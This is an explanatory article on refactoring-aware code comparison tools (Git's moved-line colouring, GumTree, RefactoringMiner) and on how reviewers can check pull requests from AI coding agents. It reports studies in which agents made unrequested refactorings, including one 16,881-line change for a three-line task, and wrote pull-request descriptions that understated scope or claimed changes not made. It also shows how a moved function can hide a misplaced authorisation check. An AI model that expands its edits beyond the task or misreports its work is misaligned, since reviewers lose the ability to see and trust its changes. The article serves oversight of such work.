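# Refactoring-aware code comparison for checking the work of AI coding agents

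## What can a code move hide from a reviewer?

Refactoring-aware code comparison is a group of techniques for showing what changed between two versions of a program when some of the code has also been moved or restructured. Programmers often move a function to another file, split a long function in two or rename a class, and they usually want the program to work exactly as before. Ordinary comparison tools show moved code as a deletion in one place and an addition in another, so a small alteration made during the move is easy to overlook. A reviewer has to decide whether to accept the change, which may come from a colleague or from a coding agent, an AI system that plans, edits and tests code with little human help.

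### Commits, pull requests and line diffs

Over 90% of developers report using the version control system Git, according to Glodny (2025) in *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge*. Glodny explains that a commit stores a snapshot of the whole repository, the collection of files that Git tracks, and a pointer to the previous snapshot, although programmers talk about a commit as a set of changes. Git doesn't record what the programmer did between snapshots, and computes the differences only when someone asks for them. So if a programmer cuts a function out of one file and pastes it into another, the history doesn't mark this as a single action, and a tool has to infer that the function moved.

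A pull request is a proposed set of commits that other people review before anyone merges it into the main version. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024) cite data on more than 250,000 developers, who spent 41 minutes a day reviewing and understanding code changes, compared with 52 minutes writing code. Reviewers mostly read a line diff, which shows only deleted and added lines. GitHub's pull requests, the review system Gerrit and an in-house tool at Meta all use the Myers algorithm to produce line diffs.

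*An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) describes that algorithm, which finds the shortest list of deletions and insertions that turns one sequence into another. Equivalently, it finds the longest series of lines that both versions contain in the same order, and treats every other line as deleted or added. For instance, it can turn ABCABBA into CBABAC by keeping CABA, deleting three letters and inserting two.

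A diff lists only deleted and added lines, so it has no entry for a move. Suppose a file contains a long function followed by a short one, and a programmer puts the short one first. The diff algorithm matches lines that appear in the same order in both versions, so it can't match both functions in full. It matches the long one and reports the short one as deleted below and added above. Git's other diff algorithms choose the matching lines differently but produce the same two kinds of edit. A function moved to another file also appears as a deletion and an addition, because Git compares files in pairs. By default, Git treats a deleted file and a new one as a rename if about half the content matches, but it has no such test for a single function.

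### Refactoring and behaviour

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing its external behaviour, and programmers have catalogued the common operations by name. *A Survey of Refactoring Detection Techniques Based on Change History Analysis* (Choi, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Move Method, which moves a method (a function that belongs to a class) to another class. Another operation, Extract Method, turns part of a long method into a new method.

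A behaviour change is any difference in outputs, errors, stored state or other effects that someone outside the code could observe. This is broader than William Opdyke's original definition of preserved behaviour, which requires the same inputs to give the same outputs before and after refactoring. *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues, 2021) quotes that definition. Reviewers generally care about more than return values, because a function can return the same number as before and still write something different to a database or fail with a different error.

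The definition of refactoring describes what the programmer means to do, but real commits often include other work too. A refactoring is pure if no other edit is mixed into the code it touches. A tangled change is a commit or pull request that combines refactoring with other work, such as a bug fix or a new feature. Choi and colleagues cite earlier findings that programmers often refactor while doing something else. A tangled commit can be easy to read if the refactoring is in one file and the bug fix is in another, but it is much harder to read when the fix, or a mistake, is inside the code that moved.

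### A misplaced authorisation check

In 2017 Stefan Beller, a programmer at Google, added an option to Git's *diff.c*, the source file that produces Git's diffs, to give moved lines a colour of their own. The commit message explains that when a patch mostly moves blocks of code around, it is tedious to check that every block arrived unaltered. It then works through what Beller called a "potentially malicious patch", in which a function moves and its authorisation check ends up below the operation it was supposed to guard. Beller also put a shorter version of the case into the tests for Git's *diff.c*. There the function `secure_foo` leaves the file `main.c` and reappears in `test.c`:

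```
main.c
-int secure_foo(struct user *u)
-{
-    if (!u->is_allowed_foo)
-        return;
-    foo(u);
-}

test.c
+int secure_foo(struct user *u)
+{
+    foo(u);
+    if (!u->is_allowed_foo)
+        return;
+}
```

In the old version, the function returns before calling `foo(u)` if the user lacks permission. In the new version, `foo(u)` runs for every user before the permission check, so the check no longer protects anything.

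An ordinary line diff shows this as seven red lines in one file and seven green lines in another (the seventh is a blank line). Every deleted line appears unchanged among the added ones. A reviewer who checks whether the new code still contains the authorisation check will find it. The diff doesn't connect the red block to the green one, and in a large pull request there may be a dozen other files between them.

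Git's `plain` mode colours every moved line the same way, which would connect the two blocks but not show the reordering. According to Git's manual, the mode is not much use for finding out whether a block kept its lines in the same order when it moved. Beller's `zebra` mode looks for whole blocks that moved intact and alternates between two colours where one block meets the next. A function that moves unaltered appears in one solid colour, while `secure_foo` appears in stripes because the check and the call have changed places.

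Beller argued that the alternating colours were needed because reordered lines are easier to hide in a larger block of moved code. The commit message includes no measurements to support this, but it is plausible. A reviewer can compare two copies of a six-line function by eye. If three hundred moved lines all appear in one colour, the reviewer would have to compare the copies line by line to find two lines that had swapped places, and the single colour gives them a reason not to check.

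### How Git finds a moved block

The search is greedy, so it takes the longest block it can from the current line and does not go back. For an added line, Git looks up every identical deleted line, and each is a possible start for a moved block. At the next added line, Git keeps only the candidates whose next line in the old code matches it. When no candidate is left, the block ends and a new one begins. In `secure_foo`, the header and opening brace match the old code, but the next added line is `foo(u)` where the old code has the `if`, so the block ends. The call forms a second block, the check a third, and the closing brace and blank line a fourth.

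Beller first tried a simpler method, identifying each line by its neighbours, but gave it up because it fails on repetitive files. If B and C are swapped in a file whose thirteen lines are AXYZBXYZCXYZD, both still have X, Y and Z on either side, so checking three lines in each direction doesn't reveal the swap. The greedy search detects it because AXYZ is now followed by C instead of B, which makes the search start a new block.

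Very short blocks are a nuisance because identical lines, such as a lone closing brace, appear throughout a C program. Beller's first version therefore ignored groups of fewer than three adjacent moved lines. Replying to Beller on Git's mailing list, Simon Ruderich (2017) wanted to be sure that nobody could use this exemption to hide a small change in a malicious move, and suggested documenting that such lines are "colored as regular diff". They stay visible in ordinary red and green. In a follow-up change to *diff*, Jonathan Tan replaced the three-line rule with a minimum of 20 letters and digits per block, because under the old rule a block could count as moved in its old position but not in its new one, depending on the lines around it.

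The new minimum changed how Git displays the example. The two lines of the check just qualify because they contain 21 letters and digits, but the call `foo(u);` contains only four, which is too few.

| Lines as they appear in `test.c` | Ordinary line diff | `zebra`, first version | `zebra`, 20-character minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header and opening brace | green | first moved colour | first moved colour |
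| `foo(u);` | green | second moved colour | green |
| Authorisation check | green | first moved colour | first moved colour |
| Closing brace | green | second moved colour | green |

The call now looks like a new line inserted into moved code, which directs the reviewer to the right place even though it isn't quite what happened.

The colouring is off unless the user asks for it, and by default a change of indentation stops a line from matching. A harmless rename can also prevent a match. If the programmer had also changed the parameter `u` to `account`, three of the function's six lines would have differed from the originals. The remaining lines, two braces and a `return;`, total fewer than 20 characters, so the whole function would have appeared in plain red and green.

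### From lines to structure

Other tools avoid this problem by comparing the structure of the code. A parser, the program that works out the grammar of source code, builds a syntax tree with a node for each declaration, statement and expression. In the tree for `secure_foo`, the function is one node, and the `if` statement and the call are separate nodes beneath it. A structure-aware diff compares such trees, or named units such as functions and classes, and can report moves and content changes as well as additions and deletions. To do so, it needs a mapping that pairs each piece of old code with the piece of new code it became. With the right mapping, it could report that a parameter was renamed and a call moved above an `if`, where a line diff shows one function deleted and another added.

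A refactoring detector also names the operation. Choi and colleagues define the task as inferring, from two versions of a program, whether the changes between them include an operation from a refactoring catalogue. A typical output is "method X moved from class A to class B." The residual change is what remains of the diff after subtracting the detected refactorings, and ideally a reviewer could concentrate on that.

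### What the accuracy figures count

Researchers usually rate these tools by precision and recall. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the tool reports. Suppose a pull request contains ten refactorings and a detector reports eight, six of them correctly. Its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

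Now suppose that two of those ten refactorings also changed what the program does, and that another tool looks for behaviour changes. It raises four warnings and one is right, so its precision is 25% and its recall is 50%. Comparing these scores with the refactoring detector's doesn't show which tool is better, because they measure different tasks. The second tool's warning counts as correct only if the function now does something different. The detector's report that `secure_foo` moved from `main.c` to `test.c` counts as correct whether or not the authorisation check still works, so the detector could score 100% on both measures without flagging a single behaviour change.

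Some studies count correctly matched pairs of syntax-tree nodes, as Alikhanifard and Tsantalis do in their benchmark of 800 bug-fixing commits and 188 refactoring commits. A moved function contains many such pairs, and a tool can match all of them correctly even when a check in that function has stopped working.

### Pairing, display and behaviour

A reviewer of moved code needs to check separately whether the tool matched the old code to the right new code, whether the display shows any edits within the moved code, and whether the program now behaves differently.

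For `secure_foo`, Git's `plain` mode pairs the lines correctly but colours the reordered function the same way as an exact copy. The `zebra` mode shows it in stripes, so the edit is visible. Neither mode shows that users without permission can now reach `foo(u)`. Swapping two long, independent assignments could produce much the same stripes without changing what the program does. A function can also be moved to a new file word for word, appear in one solid colour, and behave differently because `foo` refers to another function there.

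## How often do coding agents mix refactoring with other changes?

Coding agents often refactor while they fix a bug or add a feature, and they often don't mention it in the commit message. Estimates of how often this happens vary a good deal, mainly because researchers count different things.

In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) counted refactorings in Java commits by coding agents. They started from AIDev, a dataset of about 933,000 pull requests that five agents opened on GitHub. After discarding toy projects such as coursework, they had 14,998 commits that changed Java code, from 1,613 projects. They ran RefactoringMiner, which detects 103 kinds of refactoring but makes some mistakes, on each commit. It reported 51,412 refactorings in 5,789 commits, about 39% of the total.

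### Refactoring missing from the commit message

Horikawa and colleagues then counted how many of these commits had a stated refactoring aim, meaning that the detector found a refactoring in the commit and the agent's message matched one of 87 keyword patterns that AlOmar and colleagues had compiled. They found 3,907 such commits (26.1%), which contained 32,611 refactorings. (Papers that cite an earlier version of the study give the number of refactorings as 15,451.) The other 18,801 refactorings, 36.6% of the total, were in commits whose messages matched none of the patterns.

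The patterns are very broad. Besides "Refactor" and "Extract", they include "Add", "Fix" and "Chang", with any ending. A commit with the message "Fix crash on empty input" counts as stating a refactoring aim if the agent also renamed a variable, so 26.1% overestimates openly declared refactoring. Horikawa and colleagues had a language model classify the purpose of the 3,907 commits, and it labeled 446 of them as bug fixes. The 36.6% probably leaves out many refactorings that a reader of the message wouldn't have expected. It could also include some that the message did describe, since "Put the parser in its own class" describes a refactoring but matches no pattern on the list.

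According to the paper, commits with a stated aim contain far more refactorings than the rest. The effect size is 0.838, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every commit in one group has more than every commit in the other. But nearly all of this difference follows from how the groups are defined, because every commit in the first group must contain a refactoring, while 9,209 of the 11,091 in the second contain none. That alone gives an effect size of 0.83. The remaining 1,882 commits contain refactoring not marked by any keyword, and they average ten refactorings each, compared with about eight in the commits with a stated aim. A few huge commits may be pulling up both averages, but the undeclared refactoring in this dataset clearly goes beyond occasional renames.

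Horikawa and colleagues break down the kinds of refactoring only for commits with a stated aim. Renaming a variable is the most common kind, at 7.6%, followed by changing a variable's type, at 6.8%. Moving a class accounts for 5.3%, but these moves occur in only 136 commits, and five of those commits contain 32% of them. A reviewer will therefore seldom see moved classes in an agent's work, but may see many at once when they do occur.

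The study has no human figure to compare with the 36.6%, so it can't show whether agents are worse than people at declaring their refactoring. Its results also mostly describe one product, OpenAI's Codex, which produced 89.3% of the commits.

### Refactoring that nobody requested

The developer may have asked for an undeclared refactoring in the prompt. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Refactoring Runaway*, avoided this problem by using a benchmark in which the task is known. The benchmark has 128 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from Java projects, each with the patch that human developers wrote to resolve it. The researchers read all 128 and confirmed that none was mainly a request for refactoring. They then took the patches that twelve language models had produced in three agent frameworks, the software that lets a model search and edit a repository. They excluded patches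 that were empty or didn't apply, and two that had rolled a whole project back to an older version, which left 3,691 patches.

On these tasks, RefactoringMiner found refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the human ones. The human patches averaged 1.75 refactorings each, compared with 0.66 for the agents' patches. The share of agent patches with refactoring varied by model, from 11% for Doubao-1.5-pro to 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by framework, from 15% for OpenHands to 26% for SWE-agent.

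Tian and colleagues also report that agents used a wider range of refactorings than human developers, 73 types compared with 46. This is weak evidence that their habits differ, because the study had 3,691 agent patches and only 128 human ones, and a larger sample will include more rare types. The extra types all came from SWE-agent. The other two frameworks used 35 and 36 types, fewer than the human developers, even though each produced more than a thousand patches.

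Refactoring that nobody requested can still be necessary. For example, a new feature may well need an extra method parameter, and adding one counts as refactoring. Of the 791 agent patches with refactoring, 398 were for issues where the human developer had also refactored. Agents refactored in about 30% of their patches for those issues, compared with 17% for issues the human developer had resolved without refactoring. The other 393 patches are better candidates for unneeded refactoring. Tian and colleagues also asked two language models to judge each refactoring, as the first step of a repair method called RefUntangle. One model flagged at least one refactoring as unnecessary or unsafe in 71% of the patches with refactoring, and the other did so in 50%. Neither model's judgments had a large-scale human check, so these figures are mostly evidence of how hard it is to agree on what a fix requires.

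In the paper's most striking case, which comes from GitHub rather than the benchmark, someone opened an issue to remove three lines of dead code, and the agent's pull request changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. In another case, the task was to raise a timeout in an unreliable test, and the agent added so much that a developer told it to "limit the changes to absolute minimum". Tian and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases show how bad it can get but not how common it is.

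### Refactoring and failed patches

Tian and colleagues used logistic regression to test whether patches with refactoring did worse, controlling for the difficulty of the issue, the model, the framework, the size of the patch and its overlap with the human solution. Patches with refactoring had much lower odds of compiling (odds ratio 0.42). At that ratio, a 50% chance of compiling falls to about 30%. They found no significant link between refactoring and passing the benchmark's tests (odds ratio 1.09, p = 0.54). A patch that doesn't compile can't pass, so many of those that failed to compile would probably have failed the tests even if they had compiled.

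The results differ by the kind of refactoring:

| Refactoring in the patch | Patches | Odds ratio, compiles | Odds ratio, passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 791 | 0.42 | 1.09 (not significant) |
| Changes to methods | 312 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Removals, such as deleting a parameter | 114 | 2.50 | 4.56 |

Changing an existing method can break a patch. In one example, an issue in the Java library Jackson called for a version of a method with a third parameter. The 22 successful agent patches added this version as a new method and kept the old one. Another patch added the parameter to the existing method and failed to compile, because the parent class required the two-parameter form.

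These associations may not be causal, because an agent that has misunderstood an issue may both refactor more and fail more. They also concern compilation failures, which are less worrying because a compiler error is hard to overlook. For a reviewer of moved code, a patch that compiles but behaves differently is a greater concern, and the regression can detect that only where a test checks the behaviour. The tests have problems too, since 17 of the 128 human patches fail them.

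### Agents compared with people

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that agents are more restrained. The researchers collected pull requests that developers made with Anthropic's Claude Code between February and April 2025, and matched them with other pull requests by the same developers in the same projects. They labelled the purposes of 213 merged agent pull requests and 221 merged human ones by hand. Refactoring was a purpose of 24.9% of the agent pull requests and 14.9% of the human ones. 39.9% of the agent pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the human ones.

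| Study | What the researchers counted | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horikawa and colleagues | Refactorings in commits with no refactoring keyword in the message | 36.6% | no comparison |
| Tian and colleagues | Patches containing refactoring that nobody had requested | 21.43% | 36.72% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Merged pull requests with more than one purpose | 39.9% | 12.2% |

The two comparisons with people are compatible. The most common combinations Watanabe and colleagues found all involve tests: a new feature with tests (9.0%), refactoring with tests (7.7%) and a bug fix with tests (7.7%). Much of the difference may therefore come from agents adding tests, which makes a reviewer's job easier. Developers on GitHub can also tell an agent to do several things at once, whereas the agents in the benchmark had one issue to resolve. On this evidence, agents produce more mixed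 pull requests than people do, but there is no good reason to think they include refactoring in bug fixes more often.

All these figures are getting old. The models that Tian and colleagues studied, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025. Later agents are much more capable, and they may refactor less clumsily or refactor more. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026) measures unneeded edits of every kind, so its results can't simply update the 21.43%. It starts with patches that resolved their issue, traces each part to the step in which the agent wrote it, and reverts that part to test whether the patch needed it. This is a better test of necessity than comparison with a single human patch, because a problem can have several good solutions.

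### Descriptions that don't match the code

The pull request's description is the obvious place for a reviewer to learn that a change includes refactoring. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 agent pull requests from AIDev on how well the description matched the code. They found a serious mismatch in 406 of them (1.7%). Among the 1,553 refactoring pull requests, 54 had a serious mismatch (3.5%).

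They also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. The most common fault overall was describing changes that the agent hadn't made (45.4%). In refactoring pull requests, it was understated scope (40.5%), where the description left out significant changes. Understated scope is the worse fault for someone reviewing moved code, because a reviewer who looks for a described change will soon notice that it's missing, but may not notice a change that the description leaves out.

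The 1.7% is probably too low. When Gong and colleagues checked the score against 600 pull requests they had labelled by hand, its precision was 74% and its recall 55%, so it missed nearly half of the clear mismatches. The score is also crude, because it compares only the length of the description with the amount of code changed, the kinds of file mentioned with the kinds modified, and the wording with the type of task. If an agent moved `secure_foo` but put its authorisation check in the wrong place, the description "Move `secure_foo` to `test.c`" would probably still score well on all three.

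*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It measures how similar descriptions and diffs are in wording and meaning, and finds that agents' descriptions generally fit their code well. But similarity of meaning mostly reflects whether two texts are about the same thing, so a description can score well by discussing the right function even if it leaves out some of the changes to it.

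Pull requests labelled as refactoring can also contain other changes. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026) examined 438 agent pull requests that AIDev classes as refactoring. The recurring operations they catalogued include security fixes, which normally change what a program does with at least some inputs. They also ran Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky practices, before and after each change. It reported more problems afterwards in 4.7% of the files, mainly risky habits and few severe vulnerabilities. Maintainers merged 73.5% of the pull requests, including 27 that introduced new Bandit findings.

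### How many agent pull requests people review

Undeclared refactoring matters less if someone reads the code carefully. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of review on 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories. They found none on 61.38%. About 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and the remaining 15.9% had visible human participation.

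People took a visible part in about the same share of agent and human pull requests in repositories with both kinds, at 30.1% and 30.8%. About 26% of their comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a command to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Duma and colleagues point out that a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, so the count may miss some reviews. It may also overstate review, because they counted a bare "LGTM" ("looks good to me") as human review.

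More recent data suggest that human review of agent pull requests has become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human rate of about 14% by early 2026. However, in 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

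Review also seems to change little. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually inspected 364 merged agent pull requests and found neither an exchange of feedback nor commits by a reviewer in 79.1% of them. One or the other appeared in 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but in only one of 167 from Codex. Reviewers may have read some of the rest and found nothing to change.

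In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that their willingness to review AI-written pull requests depended partly on a limited scope and a clear rationale. Unrequested refactoring widens the scope, and if the description doesn't mention it, reviewers aren't told why it was done.

### Undeclared and deliberate changes

None of these studies measures deliberate concealment. Horikawa and colleagues counted refactoring that agents hadn't declared, and Tian and colleagues counted refactoring that nobody had requested. Both have innocent explanations. Developers often tidy up code while fixing it, and Tian and colleagues suggest that models learn the habit from the repositories in their training data. An agent may also leave refactoring undeclared because it writes short commit messages.

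The understated descriptions that Gong and colleagues found look more suspicious, since the agents left out something significant. But people in a hurry do that too, and the researchers only compared the descriptions with the code, which doesn't show why something is missing. To establish concealment, they would need evidence that an agent recognised that the reviewer might object to a change and left it out of the description for that reason.

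An agent that accidentally misplaced the check in `secure_foo` would produce the same diff as a malicious programmer, and the commit data in these studies isn't enough to distinguish the two.

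## How do the tools recognise moved and restructured code?

Structure-aware tools map old code to new code by looking for similarities between the two. The tools differ in what they compare, and what a tool compares determines whether a small edit shows up in its result.

### An extracted method with one changed operator

The example for this section is in Java and adapts a real commit. A storage program has to place a block of data in one of several directories. Its method `choose` picks the directory with the most free space, provided the block fits:

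```java
Dir choose(Tier tier, long size) {
    Dir best = null;
    if (tier.isOnline()) {
        long most = size;
        for (Dir dir : tier.dirs()) {
            if (dir.free() >= most) {
                most = dir.free();
                best = dir;
            }
        }
    }
    return best;
}
```

A coding agent extracts the search into a new method called `roomiest`:

```java
Dir choose(Tier tier, long size) {
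    Dir best = null;
    if (tier.isOnline()) {
        best = roomiest(tier, size);
    }
    return best;
}

Dir roomiest(Tier tier, long size) {
    Dir best = null;
    long most = size;
    for (Dir dir : tier.dirs()) {
        if (dir.free() > most) {
            most = dir.free();
            best = dir;
        }
    }
    return best;
}
```

During the refactoring, `>=` has become `>`. Suppose the block needs 100 bytes and the only directory with room for it has exactly 100 bytes free. The old code returns that directory, but the new code returns `null`.

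Git's line diff shows six lines deleted and twelve added. The loop has less indentation in its new place, so Git can't match its lines. The diff shows both versions of the condition, one in red and one in green, with twelve other lines between them. Git also shows the last four lines of the old `choose` as unchanged lines at the end of `roomiest`, because the closing braces and `return best;` happen to match.

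### How GumTree pairs two syntax trees

*Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing* (Falleri, Morandat and colleagues, 2014) describes GumTree, one of the best-known structure-aware diff tools. GumTree parses the old and new versions of a file into syntax trees, in which every node has a label for its grammatical type and may also have a value, such as a variable's name. It then builds a mapping between the two trees and derives a list of edits from it.

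Deriving the edits is easier than finding the mapping, because a fast algorithm for deriving them already existed. Finding the shortest list of edits is NP-hard once the list can include moves, so no known method does it efficiently for every large tree. GumTree instead uses rules of thumb to find the mapping, in two phases.

In the first phase, GumTree works from the top down, starting with the tallest subtrees and looking for identical ones in the other version. If it finds a match, it also pairs every node inside. If it doesn't, it tries the subtree's children. It skips subtrees below a minimum height because single identifiers such as `dir` would match all over the file. Falleri and colleagues recommend a minimum of 2. If a subtree has several identical counterparts, GumTree first pairs the unambiguous subtrees, then prefers the counterpart whose parent has the most in common with the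 subtree's own parent.

The second phase works from the bottom up and pairs containers, such as loops and methods, whose contents are similar but not identical. Two containers are candidates if they have the same label and some of the nodes beneath them already match. GumTree scores each candidate pair with the dice coefficient:

dice(t₁, t₂) = 2 × (nodes beneath t₁ already paired with nodes beneath t₂) ÷ (nodes beneath t₁ + nodes beneath t₂)

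The score is 0 if nothing beneath the two containers matches and 1 if everything does. GumTree accepts the highest-scoring candidate if its score is above 0.5, the recommended threshold. It then searches the unmatched nodes inside the accepted pair for further matches. The original version does this with an exact algorithm that can take cubic time, so it uses the algorithm only on subtrees of fewer than 100 nodes. *Analyzing Iterative Improvements to Structural Code Diffs* describes a later variant, GumTree Simple, which replaces the exact algorithm with a simpler heuristic.

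The finished list of edits can contain four kinds of entry: add a node, delete a node, update a node's value, and move a subtree. In an example from Falleri and colleagues, a public method returns "Foo!" when `i` is 0. In the new version the method is private, returns "Bar" for 0, and returns "Foo!" for −1. GumTree describes the change in nine edits. Seven add nodes, one changes `public` to `private`, and one moves the old `return "Foo!"` statement into the new branch. The programmer could equally have typed "Bar" over "Foo!" and written the new branch from scratch. The two files would be the same either way, so any mapping is an interpretation of what happened.

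### GumTree on the example

GumTree shows the changed operator as a single edit, so a reviewer doesn't have to find it in two blocks of text. The block with the two assignments is identical in both versions, so the first phase pairs all 11 of its nodes. The `if` statement around the block has 16 nodes beneath it in each version. At least 11 of them match, which gives a score of at least 2 × 11 ÷ (16 + 16), or about 0.69, and GumTree pairs the two statements. The comparisons inside them have the same label but different values, so the list of edits contains an update from `>=` to `>`.

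But GumTree matches the methods incorrectly. With the node types that Falleri and colleagues use, the old `choose` has 55 nodes beneath it, `roomiest` has 50 and the new `choose` has 31, though the exact numbers depend on the parser. The old `choose` shares 48 nodes with `roomiest`, for a score of 0.91, and only 24 with the new `choose`, for a score of 0.56. GumTree can pair the old method with only one new method, so it picks `roomiest`. The reviewer would conclude that the agent had renamed `choose` to `roomiest` and written a new method called `choose`.

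Alikhanifard and Tsantalis found the same mistake in a commit to Buck, Facebook's build tool. A programmer had extracted almost the whole body of `getAllPaths` into a new method, `getAllPathsWork`, and GumTree presented this as a rename. Treating the change as a rename gives a shorter list of edits, because most statements stay where they were. Falleri and colleagues wanted edits that reflect what the developer meant to do, but they also treated a shorter list as a better one, and here the two aims conflict.

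### Five limits of tree comparison

Alikhanifard and Tsantalis identify five limits in GumTree and similar tools. They are presenting a competing tool, but they illustrate each limit with a real commit.

**One-to-one mappings.** GumTree can pair a node with only one other node, so it can't correctly match every copy when a programmer merges duplicated code. The storage example comes from such a commit, to the storage system Alluxio. The same loop appeared twice in a method called `allocateBlock`, and the programmer extracted both copies into one new method. GumTree paired one copy with the new method and the other with unrelated new code. In the benchmark that Alikhanifard and Tsantalis built, 27.6% of the refactoring commits require mapping one piece of code to several, or several to one, compared with 3.1% of the bug fixes.

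The Alluxio programmer also changed `>=` to `>`, but lowered the starting value from `blockSize` to `blockSize - 1`. Sizes are whole numbers of bytes, so a directory with exactly enough space still qualifies. However, when directories have equal free space, the old code took the last of them within one pass of the loop, and the new code takes the first. A reviewer has to see both edits and connect them to work that out.

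GumTree pairs only nodes with the same label, but a label can be too general to prevent incompatible matches. The Java parser gives the label `SimpleName` to type names, variable names and method names. In a commit to Checkstyle, a programmer replaced a loop with an equivalent chain of method calls, and GumTree paired the loop variable `resource` with the name of the method `stream`. That match doesn't help a reviewer confirm that the new code does the same as the old.

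**Language independence.** GumTree works with any language that has a parser because it doesn't use information about what the code means. This also prevents it from using some helpful clues. For example, if part of a method disappears and a call to a new method appears in the same place, the missing code is probably in the new method. To use that clue, a tool has to recognise method calls and identify which methods they refer to. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis consider language independence the root cause of all the other limits. But giving it up takes a lot of work, since somebody has to write and maintain the rules for each language.

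**GumTree does not recognise refactorings.** In a commit to Spring Boot, a programmer renamed the variable `object` to `item` and moved an expression into a new variable, `itemKey`. GumTree correctly paired `object` with `item` at the top of the loop, but paired it with `itemKey` a few lines later. A tool that recognised the rename could have paired `object` with `item` throughout. Refactorings often overlap with other edits. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite an earlier finding that developers edited or further refactored 46% of refactored program elements in the same commit.

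GumTree compares the old and new versions of one file at a time, so it can't match code that moves between files. In a commit to the database Crate, a programmer moved several methods between classes. GumTree paired methods that had left a file with unrelated ones that had arrived, as if the programmer had renamed them. If the agent had put `roomiest` in a different file, GumTree would have shown the loop as deleted from one file and added to another, and the operator change would have been as hard to find as in a line diff. An extension called Staged Tree Matching reduces the problem by comparing the unmatched subtrees from all the changed files.

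### How RefactoringMiner pairs classes and methods

RefactoringMiner began as a refactoring detector, and version 3.0 added a structure-aware diff. It takes all the changed files in a commit together and pairs the larger units before looking at individual statements. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis describe four phases:

1. RefactoringMiner pairs classes, methods and fields whose signatures haven't changed. A method's signature is its name and the types of its parameters.
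2. Inside each pair of classes, it compares the statements of every leftover old method with those of every leftover new method, and keeps the best pairs. This phase finds renamed methods and changed parameters.
3. It pairs the leftover classes according to the methods and fields they have in common, which reveals classes that someone renamed or moved. It then repeats the first two phases inside them.
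4. It compares the methods that are still left over, whichever class they belong to. This phase finds methods that moved between classes and files.

In the storage example, the first phase pairs the old `choose` with the new `choose` because their signatures match. `roomiest` remains as an added method, so RefactoringMiner avoids GumTree's false rename before comparing any statements.

### How RefactoringMiner pairs statements

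When comparing two methods, RefactoringMiner first pairs statements that have no body, such as assignments and `return` statements, in up to three passes. The first pass pairs statements with identical text at the same nesting depth, and runs only if the two methods have the same arrangement of loops and conditions. The second pairs statements with identical text at any depth. The third pairs statements whose text becomes identical after certain replacements. RefactoringMiner then pairs loops, `if` statements and other statements with bodies in two further passes, using the pairs it has already found inside them.

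Many other detectors measure how similar two pieces of code are and accept any pair above a threshold, which may need adjusting for each project. RefactoringMiner has no such threshold for statements. It tries replacing parts of one statement with the corresponding parts of the other, such as one variable with another, and accepts the pair only if the two texts become identical. It also records the replacements, which matter most to a reviewer. If it consistently replaced `object` with `item`, it can report that the programmer renamed a variable. In the storage example, it can pair the two `if` statements by replacing `>=` with `>`, and the reviewer needs to see that replacement.

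Extracted code often needs more adjustment than this. Dig, Tsantalis and colleagues (2018), in *Accurate and Efficient Refactoring Detection in Commit History*, work through a case in which the original statement was inside a loop:

```java
addresses[i] = new Address("127.0.0.1", PORTS.incrementAndGet());
```

The programmer extracted it into a new method, `createAddress(String host, int port)`, where it became:

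```java
return new Address(host, port);
```

As text, the two statements are only about 30% similar. RefactoringMiner makes them identical in three steps. First, it sets aside the assignment and the `return` and compares only the expressions that follow, which Dig and colleagues call abstraction. Next, it looks up the arguments that the calling code passes to `createAddress` and substitutes them for `host` and `port`, which they call argumentization. That gives `new Address("127.0.0.1", ports.incrementAndGet())`. Finally, it resolves the remaining difference, `ports` instead of `PORTS`, with an ordinary replacement.

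These steps compare text, so they don't show that the code does the same thing. `PORTS` was a shared counter, while `ports` is a counter that the caller supplies, which may or may not be the same one. The text matches equally well in both cases.

Repeated statements, typically ones like `return` and `break`, are another difficulty. In the benchmark of Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 76% of the commits contain at least two identical statements. Version 3.0 therefore has more detailed rules for choosing between candidate matches. For instance, it checks whether the statements just before and after also match, and how similar the surrounding blocks are.

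RefactoringMiner also uses the place where an extracted method is called. In the storage example, the agent put the call to `roomiest` inside `if (tier.isOnline())`. The extracted code therefore probably came from inside that `if`, and RefactoringMiner looks for it only there. If the new method is called in two places, RefactoringMiner searches the part of the old code that corresponds to each call. This is how it paired both copies of the loop in the Alluxio commit with the single new one.

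### The rule for Extract Method

RefactoringMiner reports an Extract Method when four conditions hold:

- The method is new in this commit.
- The original method didn't call it before.
- The original method calls it now.
- The new method has more matched statements than unmatched ones.

Dig and colleagues write the last condition as |M| > |U_T2|, where M is the set of matched pairs and U_T2 the set of unmatched statements in the new method. `roomiest` has seven statements:

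| Statement in `roomiest` | Counterpart in the old search code |
|---|---|
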